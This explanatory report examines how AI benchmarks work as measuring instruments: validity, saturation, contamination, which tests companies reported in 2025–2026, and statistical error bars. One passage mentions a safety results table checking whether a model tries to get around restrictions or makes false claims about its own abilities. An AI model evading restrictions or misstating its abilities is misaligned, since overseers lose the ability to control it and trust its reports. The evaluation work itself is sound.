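# Why widely used AI benchmarks can be weak measuring instruments

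## What is an AI benchmark, and what makes one a good measuring instrument?

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of test questions or tasks, called items, and a rule for scoring the answers. Researchers give the same items to many models, score each model's answers and compare the scores. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) traces the word to land surveying, where a bench mark was a groove in a fixed surface that supported a levelling rod and gave surveyors a common reference point for heights.

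AI researchers took up benchmarking in the late 1980s under pressure from DARPA, the US defence research agency. For two decades, DARPA had funded research that promised advances in machine translation and machine vision, but it had no good way to tell whether anyone was making progress. According to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025), the agency responded by setting a concrete problem, publishing data for building a solution, and scoring every team on data that no team had seen.

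Benchmarks have since become part of how companies sell models and how governments regulate them. Companies usually list benchmark scores when they announce a new model. Eriksson and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing to get a high score on one benchmark, ARC-AGI. The EU's AI Act gives benchmarks a role in deciding which general-purpose models pose systemic risk. These uses all assume that the scores measure something worth knowing and that the commonly reported benchmarks are reasonable ways to measure it.

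### From one question to a ranking

One example of a benchmark is MMLU, introduced in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020). The researchers gathered multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects from practice exams and other free sources. One question is how many numbers are in the list 25, 26, …, 100. The options are (A) 75, (B) 76, (C) 22 and (D) 23, and the correct answer is B because the list includes both 25 and 100.

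The evaluator builds a prompt from a line announcing multiple-choice questions about high school mathematics, up to five solved examples, the new question with its four options, and the word "Answer:". A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Hendrycks and colleagues looked only at the probabilities of the letters A, B, C and D and took the likeliest of the four as the model's answer. If that letter is B, the item scores 1; otherwise it scores 0. The benchmark score is the average over all n items:

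score = (x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ) / n, where each x is 1 or 0.

MMLU's test set has 14,079 items. Blind guessing gets about 25% of them right. The largest version of GPT-3, then OpenAI's language model, got 43.9%, or about 6,200 items, compared with an estimated 89.8% for human experts. Ranking models by score keeps their order but not the gaps between them, so a lead of twenty points and a lead of a fifth of a point can both appear as a difference of one place.

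An MMLU score depends on how the answers are scored, so programs that score them differently are, strictly speaking, running different benchmarks. In 2023, users of a public leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, noticed that Meta's LLaMA models scored far lower there than in Meta's own paper. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* explained that three popular programs scored the same items in three ways. The original program compared the probabilities of the four letters, as above. Another took the likeliest token from the model's whole vocabulary, so a model whose first choice was "Zygote" got no credit, even if it preferred the right letter among the four. The leaderboard's own program compared the probabilities of the complete answer texts. LLaMA-65B beat Falcon-40B by 63.6% to 55.8% under the original method but lost by 48.8% to 52.7%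 on the leaderboard.

People read a benchmark score in two ways. NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 notice from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, separates benchmark accuracy, the share of the benchmark's items that a model gets right, from generalized accuracy, the share it would get right across the whole population of similar questions. Generalized accuracy is less certain because the items are only a sample, so two models can differ clearly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Freiesleben and Zezulka list the assumptions that connect the two: the items are independent of the models (no model was trained on them), they are independent draws from one population, and there are enough of them.

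### What a good instrument needs

A test is reliable to the degree that repeating it, or making trivial changes to it, gives the same result. Popular multiple-choice tests have been unreliable in this sense. In *When Benchmarks are Targets*, Alzahrani, Alyahya and colleagues (2024) found that reordering the answer options, or changing how the model's answer was extracted, could move a model up to eight places in the ranking.

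Construct validity is the degree to which a score supports claims about the ability or trait (the "construct") that the benchmark's makers say it measures. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 benchmarks, breaks a test into a phenomenon, a task and a metric. For GSM8K, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is answering grade-school word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the official answer. Concluding from a 95% score on GSM8K that a model reasons well requires much more construct validity than concluding that it can solve grade-school word problems.

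Psychologists, who developed these ideas for intelligence and personality tests, look for several kinds of evidence of validity. Convergent validity means that tests of the same concept agree. *Validity*, a textbook chapter from Stanford AIMS Lab, gives the example that models that excel on GSM8K should also excel on MATH, a set of competition problems, if both measure mathematical reasoning. Discriminant validity means that tests of different concepts agree less, so GSM8K results should be closer to MATH results than to results on a test of common sense. Predictive validity means that scores predict something outside the test. A coding benchmark has predictive validity if the models that score high on it later prove more useful to working programmers.

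Researchers often express agreement between two tests as a rank correlation (Spearman's coefficient), which runs from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones. A low correlation is hard to interpret. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) points out that two reasoning tests may disagree because one is bad, or because their makers define "reasoning" in different but equally defensible ways. Few if any benchmarks have a validation record that would show which explanation is correct.

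Discrimination is a benchmark's ability to separate stronger from weaker models beyond noise. Despite the similar name, it is different from discriminant validity. *Benchmark Health Index* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measures it partly by the share of model pairs whose scores differ by more than 2% of the benchmark's observed range. About 91% of pairs exceed that threshold on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions, compared with 62% on GSM8K. The threshold is a rule of thumb, and the resulting percentage means little when there are few models. HumanEval, an older programming test, reaches 100%, but with only four models, which make six pairs.

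Headroom is the gap between the best current scores and the highest attainable score. On MNIST, a test of reading handwritten digits, current methods reach about 99.87%, which is 0.13 percentage points below 100%. The highest attainable score may be less than 100% because of answer-key errors, which are items whose official answer or automatic check is wrong. A model that answers such an item correctly is marked wrong.

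A benchmark is saturated when the best models score near the ceiling and evaluators can no longer reliably tell them apart. For example, five leading models might all score between 98% and 99%, with differences within the noise. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) require both conditions in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, which turns saturation into a numerical index. If the leading models cluster at 40%, they call it stagnation, since better models' scores may still spread out. They consider reaching human level neither necessary nor sufficient for saturation, though others use the word to mean exactly that. Hugging Face's *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again* cited models reaching baseline human performance on MMLU and two other tests as a reason for replacing the leaderboard's benchmarks.

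Contamination is the presence of benchmark items, or close variants, in a model's training data. A model trained on a web page with the MMLU questions and answers may recall the answers instead of working them out. To prevent this, NIST launched a testing programme in July 2026 whose data developers cannot access, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*.

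### A test can pass on one count and fail on another

Good internal statistics don't guarantee that a benchmark measures what it is meant to measure. Stanford AIMS Lab gives the hypothetical example of a coding benchmark whose items come from a popular programming-tutorial site, and whose top-scoring models were trained on that site. The rankings barely change between runs, and the gaps between models may be wide, but the ranking reflects which models memorised the tutorials. Adding more items of the same kind or tightening the error bars would not reveal this.

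BBQ, a bias test made up of questions about people from different social groups, may be a real example of a test that measures the wrong thing. Desai and colleagues ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that the ranking by BBQ accuracy correlates more strongly with rankings on reasoning tests than with rankings on other bias tests. A buyer who picked the model with the highest BBQ accuracy might well be picking the better reasoner. However, safety tests that share a label often agree only weakly with one another, so the other bias tests are an unreliable standard for judging BBQ.

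A benchmark can also discriminate well between models but have little headroom, or the reverse. On Zhu and colleagues' 0-to-1 scales, Tau2-bench-Telecom, a test of AI agents in telecom customer support, scores 0.90 for discrimination and 0.11 for resistance to saturation. It separates models well overall, but the best ones have little room left to improve. ZeroBench, a set of hard questions about images, has the opposite profile, with 0.52 for discrimination and 0.87 for resistance to saturation.

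A saturated test can still be valid. Akhtar and colleagues stress that when the best models converge near the ceiling of a well-made test, they may simply have mastered the task. But an evaluator can no longer use the test to choose between them.

### Four ways to count popularity

Adoption, meaning how widely people use a benchmark, has no single measure either. The oldest measure is the number of citations of the paper that introduced the benchmark. This count favours old benchmarks because citations accumulate, and it includes papers that criticise the benchmark as well as papers that use it.

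Counting how often benchmarks appear in company reports reflects commercial practice more closely, but a simple count gives too much weight to companies that release many models. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) examines the 2025 release announcements of eleven model builders and therefore ranks benchmarks by a geometric mean, √(builders × releases). A benchmark that one builder highlights in sixteen releases scores √(1 × 16) = 4, while one that four builders highlight in sixteen releases between them scores √(4 × 16) = 8.

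The answer still depends on whose announcements go into the count. LiveCodeBench, a programming test, ranks first in announcements of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and fourteenth in those of closed models. The answer also depends on the type of document. Baack and colleagues found no bias or safety benchmarks in any of the announcements, because companies typically put those results in model cards, the more technical documents that accompany a release. BBQ therefore does not appear in their count, although Desai and colleagues report that BBQ accuracy is often the only bias measure in recent commercial releases.

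Another way to measure how widely a benchmark is used is to count the models with a published score on it. Among 117 models released between 2025 and April 2026, Zhu and colleagues found 61 with a score on AIME 2025 (a mathematics competition), 47 on MMLU-Pro (a harder successor to MMLU), 10 on GSM8K and 4 on HumanEval. Akhtar and colleagues give HumanEval as an example of a widely used benchmark, so a test can stay well known long after most developers have stopped reporting scores on it. Zhu and colleagues also weight each model by its estimated capability, so stronger models count for more.

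They choose not to use downloads or the stars that programmers give a code repository. A download shows that a person or an automated script fetched the files, perhaps to test a model, to train one, or for no particular reason.

### Why popularity might track quality

There is a reasonable case for trusting a benchmark that several developers chose independently. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) assumes that such a benchmark is "load-bearing evidence of capability". To decide which benchmarks to audit, it selected those that appeared in at least two of the release reports for five frontier models (models among the most capable at a given date).

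Part of the case for popular benchmarks is that more people check them. The confusion over MMLU scoring came to light because so many people were watching that leaderboard, and volunteers then rewrote the leaderboard's program to match the original method. The same flaw could have gone unnoticed for years in an obscure test. Because popular benchmarks get more scrutiny, their known faults shouldn't be held against them too readily. Of the 60 benchmarks that Akhtar and colleagues examined, 40 had documented quality problems, and those 40 were older on average than the other 20 (51.5 months against 30.9), perhaps partly because critics had had longer to examine them. But scrutiny improves measurement only if someone corrects the faulty items and companies then report scores on the corrected version.

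Wide use also makes results comparable. Readers expect authors to report a popular benchmark as a standard baseline, so that new results can be compared with older ones. A better test published last month has no older results to compare with. The benefit depends on everyone running the test in the same way. Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) describes MMLU as prominent in the evaluation of virtually every language model, but inconsistent practice hindered comparison so much that the group set up a leaderboard with standardised prompts. Comparability is a reason to keep using a test, but even perfect comparability is not evidence that the test measures reasoning.

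The most ambitious part of the case is the claim that developers select the better benchmarks, since they try many, know their own models well, and would presumably drop any they learned nothing from. For this to work, developers must be able to recognise a good test, which is difficult when, as Bean and colleagues found, only about half of benchmark papers present any evidence of construct validity. They must also choose tests for quality rather than for how well their own model scores. Their choices must be independent, because if five companies each report a test because the other four do, their choices amount to one judgement. And they must keep reassessing their choices, since a benchmark that was useful five years ago may leave no room for scores to improve.

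Eriksson and colleagues advise against trusting benchmarks just because they are well cited, since studies have repeatedly found weaknesses in leading ones. These findings are a good reason for caution, but they do not show that obscure benchmarks are any better, because critics examine famous ones far more often.

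## Which benchmarks do AI companies report, and how do they present them?

Baack and colleagues made the most detailed count of what companies report. They read the 2025 announcements of 139 model releases by eleven developers and recorded by hand all 231 benchmarks they found. The announcements for 27 of the releases included no benchmarks. They chose the developers by their results on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between two models' answers, and by their place among the notable models in Stanford's yearly AI Index. Seven are Western (the Allen Institute for AI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI) and four are Chinese (Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek and Z.ai).

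This tally required some decisions. The researchers counted "HumanEval" and "HumanEval Pass@1" as one benchmark because the second name only adds the scoring method. LiveCodeBench gains new problems over time, so when a company gave no date for its version, they inferred one from the model's release date and the footnotes. For the analysis, they merged different sizes of the same model into one release, since some developers publish many sizes and others only one.

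### The 2025 ranking

Baack and colleagues score each benchmark as √(developers × releases), so a benchmark that many developers report can outrank one that appears in more releases. A benchmark that nine developers list in a total of eighteen releases scores about 12.7, while one that a single developer lists in twenty releases scores about 4.5. The number of releases still matters, but less than in a plain count, because quadrupling it only doubles the score if the number of developers stays the same.

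The fifteen most popular benchmarks of 2025, with their separate ranks among Western and Chinese developers, were:

| Overall rank | Benchmark | Content | Western rank | Chinese rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | AIME 2025 | Mathematics competition | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 1 | 8 |
| 3 | LiveCodeBench | Programming problems | 6 | 1 |
| 4 | MMLU-Pro | Harder successor to MMLU | 7 | 2 |
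| 5 | AIME 2024 | Mathematics competition | 4 | 4 |
| 6 | MMMU | College-level questions with images | 2 | 30 |
| 7 | SWE-bench Verified | Repairs to real software projects | 5 | 5 |
| 8 | SimpleQA | Short factual questions | 8 | 6 |
| 9 | Humanity's Last Exam | Very hard academic questions | 12 | 8 |
| 10 | MMLU | Questions in 57 subjects | 14 | 8 |
| 11 (tie) | MATH | Competition mathematics | 11 | 12 |
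| 11 (tie) | MMMLU | MMLU's test questions in translation | 8 | 45 |
| 13 (tie) | Aider Polyglot | Programming in several languages | 10 | 20 |
| 13 (tie) | IF-Eval | Following explicit instructions | 13 | 12 |
| 15 | HMMT 2025 | Mathematics tournament | 20 | 11 |

AIME 2025 comes first overall without coming first in either column. It ranks third with both groups, and third again for both closed and open-weight models, so it won through breadth. Many of the tests below it have a more regional following. MMMU is second among Western developers and thirtieth among Chinese ones, and someone who read only American announcements could easily take it for a universal standard. (At one point in their discussion Baack and colleagues call GPQA Diamond the most frequently highlighted benchmark, but their ranking and their frequency figures both put AIME 2025 ahead.)

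Mathematics is the most common subject on the list. Four of the fifteen benchmarks are purely mathematical, and the researchers count six more as partly mathematical. Six is a generous count because it includes GPQA Diamond, whose questions are all in chemistry, physics and biology according to the study's own breakdown.

During 2025, companies began to shift towards tests of agents, meaning models that use tools and carry out tasks in several steps. The share of announcements that included agent tests rose over the year, while the shares that included mathematics, coding and general reasoning tests fell. All twelve benchmarks that the researchers classed as strategic planning came out in 2025.

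### How far the announcements allow comparison

Below the top of the ranking, the developers reported few of the same benchmarks. Of the 231 benchmarks, 146 (63.2%) were each mentioned by only one developer. Of those, 89 (38.5% of the total) appeared in just one release, and the other 57 appeared in several releases by the same company. Only 17 benchmarks were mentioned by six or more of the eleven developers. The divide between Western and Chinese companies doesn't explain the low overlap, because the single-developer share is slightly higher within each group (70.3% and 64.7%), though having fewer developers in a group also raises that share.

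The most frequently reported test, AIME 2025, appeared in fewer than half (46.8%) of the releases analysed. MMMLU, the tenth most frequent, appeared in 24.5%, and HMMT 2025, the fifteenth, in 16.0%. To compare two models from their announcements alone, a reader needs a test that appears in both. If releases chose their tests independently, two releases picked at random would share AIME 2025 about 22% of the time (0.468 × 0.468) and HMMT 2025 less than 3% of the time. Real choices are not independent, so these figures are only rough, but they show that the chance of two releases sharing a test falls quickly as the test becomes less common.

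Comparison over time is also difficult. Most of the benchmarks (71.9%) came out in the last three years, and 28.1% came out in 2025. To show progress since 2022 on one of these newer tests, a developer has to run its old models on it, which may no longer be possible.

Some of this variety is harmless. The 2025 releases include models that produce images, audio and video as well as text, and there is no reason to give a video model and a coding model the same test. New abilities also need new tests, and the first company to report a new test will be the only one reporting it for a while.

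The more troubling explanation is selective reporting. Companies very likely run more tests than they publish and choose which to publish after seeing the scores. If two equally good models take the same twenty tests, each will score higher on about ten by chance. If each developer then publishes only the ten its model won, each model will look better than the other. Baack and colleagues could not measure how often this happens because they saw only the published results. They conclude that highlighted benchmarks serve less as standard measuring tools than as flexible "narrative devices" for telling a story of progress. The fragmentation is consistent with that conclusion, but it would look much the same if the companies had been building different products.

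### One test under several names

The labels companies give benchmarks are better evidence for the "narrative" reading. A company usually puts a heading above a score to tell readers what ability it represents, and Baack and colleagues compared these headings with what each benchmark was said to measure when it was introduced. LiveCodeBench describes itself as a test of coding, but only 53.7% of the release announcements that featured it presented it that way. DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai sometimes listed it under reasoning, and DeepSeek and Z.ai sometimes listed it under abilities related to agents. xAI moved it from "Coding" to "Cost-efficient Intelligence". Alibaba variously listed it under instructions, "post-training" (the later stages of training a model) and "text".

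The remaining 46.3% may not all be mislabelled, because the researchers left the label blank in their data when a company gave none, and some of these announcements may have shown the score without a heading. The label "reasoning" also has some basis, since solving a programming problem takes reasoning. But presenting a programming score as a measure of reasoning in general makes a broader claim, which needs evidence of construct validity that a heading doesn't provide. Readers also can't compare categories across companies, because one company's "reasoning" column may contain a test that another counts as coding.

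The study has some limits. It covers one year, so it cannot show whether labels used to be more consistent or the choice of tests less varied. It leaves out model cards, where a company may report far more results than in its announcement, including the bias and safety tests that were absent from the announcements. One author assigned the benchmarks to categories, and the other two reviewed the assignments and discussed the doubtful ones. Nobody classified the benchmarks independently, so there is no measure of how often two people would agree. This affects the labelling result most, because it depends on someone deciding that "text" and "coding" mean different things. The counts of developers and releases depend much less on judgement. The team published its data, so others can check both.

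### What was left by late 2026

By autumn 2026, two of the largest developers no longer reported results for most of the fifteen benchmarks. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September announcement of that model, has forty rows of results. Two are for benchmarks from the 2025 top fifteen, GPQA Diamond (96.0%) and Humanity's Last Exam (57.2% with tools). AIME 2025 and LiveCodeBench, which ranked first and third a year earlier, are absent, as are MMLU, MMLU-Pro and SWE-bench Verified.

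Anthropic followed on 9 November with *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), which describes two versions of one model, with Mythos reserved for approved organisations. A table on Anthropic's product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, compares the model with its rivals on fourteen tests. Humanity's Last Exam is the only one of the fifteen that remains, and Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% on it, again with tools. A product page is slightly different from the announcements that Baack and colleagues counted, and a developer may show fewer tests there.

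OpenAI then released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* opens with professional work, then covers computer use, coding style and cybersecurity. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026), a news summary of the launch, lists tests that fit that emphasis, including Agents' Last Exam (multi-step professional tasks), Terminal-Bench-Science (research work), FrontierCode (programming) and a test of legal assignments. None of these is among the fifteen. A news summary gives only highlights, so this is weaker evidence than the two full tables.

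The evidence for Google's Gemini 4 is weaker still. Anthropic's table gives scores for one version, Gemini 4 Carbon, on seven of its fourteen tests, none of them from the 2025 list. But Anthropic, a rival, chose those tests, so the table is little evidence of what Google itself reports.

Open-weight models made up 94 of the 139 releases in the 2025 ranking, but GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 are both closed. The fairer comparison is with the six tests that ranked highest for closed models that year: GPQA Diamond, MMMU, AIME 2025, SWE-bench Verified, AIME 2024 and Humanity's Last Exam. OpenAI kept two of them and Anthropic kept one. Even by this comparison, both companies dropped most of the older tests, though developers of open-weight models may well have kept more of them.

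### What replaced the old tests

Most of the replacements test models on job tasks instead of the school and university subjects on the 2025 list. OpenAI and Anthropic both report AutomationBench, which covers business workflows, and OSWorld, in which the model operates a computer. Anthropic also reports benchmarks for robotics and protein design, as well as the Remote Labor Index.

The GPT-6 Astra announcement also includes a table of safety results, which Baack and colleagues found in none of the 2025 announcements. The table's six rows cover such things as whether the model tries to get around restrictions and whether it makes false claims about its own abilities. OpenAI labels four of the six as internal, so they are hard for anyone else to repeat.

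Some companies now compare models on price as well as ability. OpenAI said that GPT-6.2 Astra beat Claude Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on Agents' Last Exam at 5% of the cost, according to Newsroom America. OpenAI also noted that Fable's leaderboard results exclude nine tasks on which a fallback model was used, so the two scores do not cover exactly the same tasks.

Labels still differ between companies. Anthropic lists Humanity's Last Exam under "Multidisciplinary reasoning" and Terminal-Bench-Science under "Agentic scientific research", while OpenAI lists both under "Academic". These differences are milder than those over LiveCodeBench, but a reader who added up each company's "academic" results would again be combining different sets of benchmarks.

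The new tests haven't made the announcements much easier to compare either. The tables for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 share only three tests in the same version: AutomationBench, Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 and Humanity's Last Exam with tools. Both also include FrontierCode and OSWorld, but OpenAI used FrontierCode 1.1 and OSWorld 2.0, while Anthropic used FrontierCode 2.0 and OSWorld 2.1. Both companies print scores for their competitors, which saves readers from matching up separate announcements, but the scores don't always agree. On Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1, OpenAI gives GPT-6 Astra 64.6% and Anthropic gives the same model 68.1%, perhaps because of different settings or a later run. Anthropic gave its competitor's model the higher score, so favoritism is an unlikely explanation. A three-point lead between two announcements could therefore come entirely from differences in how the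 companies ran the test.

Both companies disclose further differences in footnotes. Anthropic states that each lab's score on CyScenarioBench, a cybersecurity test, comes from its own set of tasks. On BenchCAD, a design test, OpenAI lists scores for Claude models that reflect three modifications to the evaluation. The companies still present these scores side by side, as if they measured the same thing.

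An outside evaluator can avoid much of the problem by running the same tests on every model. Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, does this. Its November 2026 article on the GPT-6.2 launch ranks GPT-6.2 Astra second to Claude Fable 5.2 on its combined index. One of its tests is called HLE-Diamond, which suggests a selection of questions from Humanity's Last Exam. If so, one of the few benchmarks remaining from the 2025 list now has more than one version, and an "HLE" score means little unless the reader knows which version was used and whether the model had tools.

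Reported scores on some newer tests are already close to the maximum. OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra "saturates" two of them, with a rounded score of 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, which tests whether models can solve unfamiliar environments. OpenAI's previous leading model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3.

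## When does a benchmark stop telling the best models apart?

Whether a benchmark can still tell the best models apart depends on how the gap between their scores compares with the amount the scores would move by chance, so a high score alone doesn't make it saturated. On a test with 10,000 items, scores of 98% and 99% show a clear difference between two models, but 30 items are too few to show a difference that small reliably.

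To estimate that amount, statisticians treat the items as a random sample from a much larger pool of similar questions. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, applies the method to language models. Suppose a model would answer a share s of the whole pool correctly. On one randomly drawn item it scores 1 with probability s and 0 with probability 1 − s. The variance of that result, meaning its average squared distance from s, is s(1 − s)² + (1 − s)s², which simplifies to s(1 − s). Averaging over n independent items divides the variance by n. The square root of what remains is the standard error, the typical distance between the measured score and the true one:

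SE = √(s(1 − s)/n)

Nobody knows the true s, so evaluators use the measured score instead. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of the score. Halving the standard error requires four times as many items.

For two models with independent results, the variances add up, so the standard error of the difference is √(SE₁² + SE₂²).

### Two scores on AIME 2025

AIME 2025 has 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 percentage points. Suppose one model solves 29 of them (96.7%) and another solves 27 (90%). The standard errors are:

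- first model: √(0.967 × 0.033 / 30) = 3.3 points
- second model: √(0.9 × 0.1 / 30) = 5.5 points
- difference: √(3.3² + 5.5²) = 6.4 points

The gap of 6.7 points is barely larger than its standard error. The 95% interval for the true difference runs from −6 to +19 points, so the second model may well be the better one. By this formula, two equally good models would score at least this far apart about 30% of the time.

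Even that calculation understates the uncertainty, because the formula works badly for small tests and for scores near 100%. For 29 out of 30, it gives an interval from 90.2% to 103.1%. For 30 out of 30, it gives a standard error of zero, which would mean there is no uncertainty at all. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found both faults when they drew error bars for one of the two 15-problem exams that make up AIME 2025. They also simulated 80,000 sets of test results of various sizes. With 100 items, the 95% intervals contained the true score only 92.5% of the time.

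The Wilson interval, one of the alternatives they recommend, gives 83.3% to 99.4% for 29 out of 30 and 88.6% to 100% for a perfect score. A model that gets every AIME problem right could therefore fail one in ten problems of the same kind.

Gaps on real leaderboards are often much smaller than 6.7 points. Artificial Analysis' *AIME 2025 Benchmark* lists top scores of 99.0%, 98.7% and 97.0%. The 0.3-point gap between first and second place is about a tenth of one problem, a difference that can only arise from averaging several runs.

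The same arithmetic shows how large a test needs to be. For scores of 94% and 92%, the two variances are 0.0564 and 0.0736, which add up to 0.13. For the two-point gap to reach 1.96 standard errors, the test needs

n = 0.13 × (1.96 / 0.02)² ≈ 1,250 items.

This is a minimum, because if the true gap is exactly two points, the measured gap will fall short of the threshold about half the time. Detecting the gap four times out of five requires about 2,550 items, since Miller's formula then uses 1.96 + 0.84 in place of 1.96. MMLU has more than that, but SWE-bench Verified has only 500.

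### What pairing and repeated runs change

These figures treat the two scores as independent, but models usually take the same test and tend to miss the same items. An evaluator can use this by subtracting one model's result from the other's on each item and averaging the differences. The variance of the difference is Var(A) + Var(B) − 2Cov(A, B), so the error is smaller when the two models' results are more strongly correlated. With a correlation of 0.5 between their item results, separating 94% from 92% takes about 630 items instead of 1,250.

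That correlation is realistic. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that the variance of a paired difference is usually close to the variance of one model's score. For two models of similar strength, that is half the variance we would expect if their scores were independent.

Pairing helps little in the AIME example because the two models disagree on so few problems. At best, the second model also missed the one problem that the first missed, plus two others, so they disagree on two problems and the first model is right on both. If the models were equally good, each disagreement would be like a coin toss, and two tosses come out the same half the time. The probability that every disagreement favors the same model drops below 5% only when there are at least six disagreements. By this test, no lead of fewer than six problems,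 or 20 points, is statistically significant on a single run of AIME 2025.

Repeated runs reduce a different source of error. A model can answer the same question correctly on one attempt and wrongly on the next, which Wang calls prediction noise. Averaging K runs divides the variance from prediction noise by K, but doesn't reduce data noise, which comes from the choice of questions. In an example of Miller's, the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions. Averaging two runs instead of using one cuts the total variance by a third, and averaging four cuts it by half, but no number of runs can cut it by more than two-thirds.

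Pairing and repetition work best together, since pairing removes much of the data noise and repetition removes the prediction noise. Wang calculates that on HumanEval, which has 164 items, the smallest significant gap between models scoring around 50% is about 11 points with neither technique, 8 points with either one, and 2 to 4 points with both. This improvement requires some extra computing but no extra items, so a reader who knows only the number of items could easily underestimate what the test can detect.

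Repeating a benchmark does not add new questions. Vals AI's *AIME*, a leaderboard from an independent evaluator, tests each model eight times on the 60 problems from 2024 and 2025. In April 2026, the top five models scored between 96.7% and 98.1%, a spread of about 1.5 points. The standard error of that difference would be 2.9 points for a single run. If all the noise came from models changing their answers between runs, eight runs would reduce the standard error to 1.0 point, and the gap would still be within noise. Pairing the results item by item might reduce the error further. Vals AI also warns that performance can vary significantly between the 2024 and 2025 problems, and rerunning the same problems cannot average out that difference.

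Vals AI has archived AIME as saturated and no longer runs new models on it. Scores in its full table range from 98.1% down to 0.4%, so the benchmark can still separate strong models from weak ones, but it can no longer rank the best.

Data noise, the variation that comes from the choice of questions, matters only to someone who wants to learn about more than the test itself. Wang gives a driving theory test with published questions as an example where it doesn't matter, because the aim is to learn those particular answers. Most people who read an AIME score want to know about mathematical ability, so the choice of problems matters to them.

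Even when a test's items are too hard to guess, scores vary by chance once several models solve some of them. Some researchers defend very small tests because guessing is so unlikely, but Wang points out that this argument holds only while success is a surprise, as when a single solved open problem is impressive without error bars. Results on *Terminal-Bench*, which tests agents on fewer than 100 tasks, need the same statistical analysis as results on a multiple-choice exam. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), which describes the mathematics evaluation platform MathArena, likewise says that the platform's proof-writing contests, some with as few as six problems, can track the field's progress but cannot reliably compare one model with another.

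Adding more items can also fail to help when another AI model grades the answers. The judge may systematically favour one model's style, and grading more answers does not reduce this error. In *Ask Which, Not How Good*, Anand (2026) measured the effect on MT-Bench, a test of open-ended conversation, with answers graded from 0 to 5. With a single judge, reliability (the share of variance in average scores that reflects real differences between models) could not exceed 0.60 across a panel of nine judges, or 0.80 across the six most modern ones, however many items were added. Asking judges to choose between two answers largely removed this limit, but an answer won 8.6 percentage points more often when shown first than when shown second.

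Readers often lack the information to do any of these calculations. Anand audited 628 papers and found that fewer than one in four stated whether the evaluation had been run more than once.

### An index of saturation

Akhtar and colleagues turned this arithmetic into an index that can be compared across benchmarks. They take the scores of the five best models, s₁ to s₅, and calculate the standard error of the difference between the first and the fifth. Instead of the number of items n, they use an effective number, n^α, with α set to 0.5 by default. A test with 900 items therefore counts as if it had 30. They then calculate

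R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE of the difference

index = exp(−R²)

When the five models have identical scores, R is 0 and the index is 1. As the gap grows relative to the noise, the index falls towards 0. Akhtar and colleagues call saturation high when the index reaches 0.7 and very high when it reaches 0.9.

If the two AIME scores above, 29/30 and 27/30, belonged to the first and fifth models, the index would depend heavily on α. With α = 1, all 30 problems count and the index is 0.34 (moderate saturation). With α = 0.5, the test counts as about 5.5 problems and the index is 0.82 (high). With α = 0, the number of problems has no effect and the index is 0.96 (very high).

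The study's own worked examples are just as sensitive. The last column of this table gives the index calculated from the same scores when every item is counted.

| Benchmark | Items | Gap between first and fifth | Index, α = 0.5 | Index, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench | 1,000 | 1.1 points | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 1.0 points | 0.92 | 0.14 |
| LiveCodeBench | 1,000 | 3.9 points | 0.77 | below 0.001 |
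| TruthfulQA | 817 | 6.7 points | 0.55 | below 0.001 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 11.4 points | 0.22 | below 0.001 |

Akhtar and colleagues found that changing α barely altered the ranking of their 60 benchmarks but moved most of them into a different one of the five categories. Raising α from 0.5 to 1 gave a rank correlation of 0.92 with the original order, but only 18.3% of benchmarks stayed in the same category. Lowering it to 0 gave a correlation of 0.88, with 23.3% in the same category. Using the top three models instead of the top five kept 48.3% in the same category. Most of the moves were to a neighbouring category. The index is therefore better for ranking benchmarks by saturation than for counting how many are saturated.

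Akhtar and colleagues chose α = 0.5 as a compromise, because their benchmarks range from a few dozen items to several hundred thousand and the largest would otherwise have tiny standard errors. Counting fewer items than a test contains is reasonable when the items are not independent, as in DROP, a reading test in which many questions share a passage. Miller found that allowing for this tripled the standard error, which is equivalent to reducing the test's 9,622 questions to about 1,000. But α = 0.5 would reduce them to only 98.

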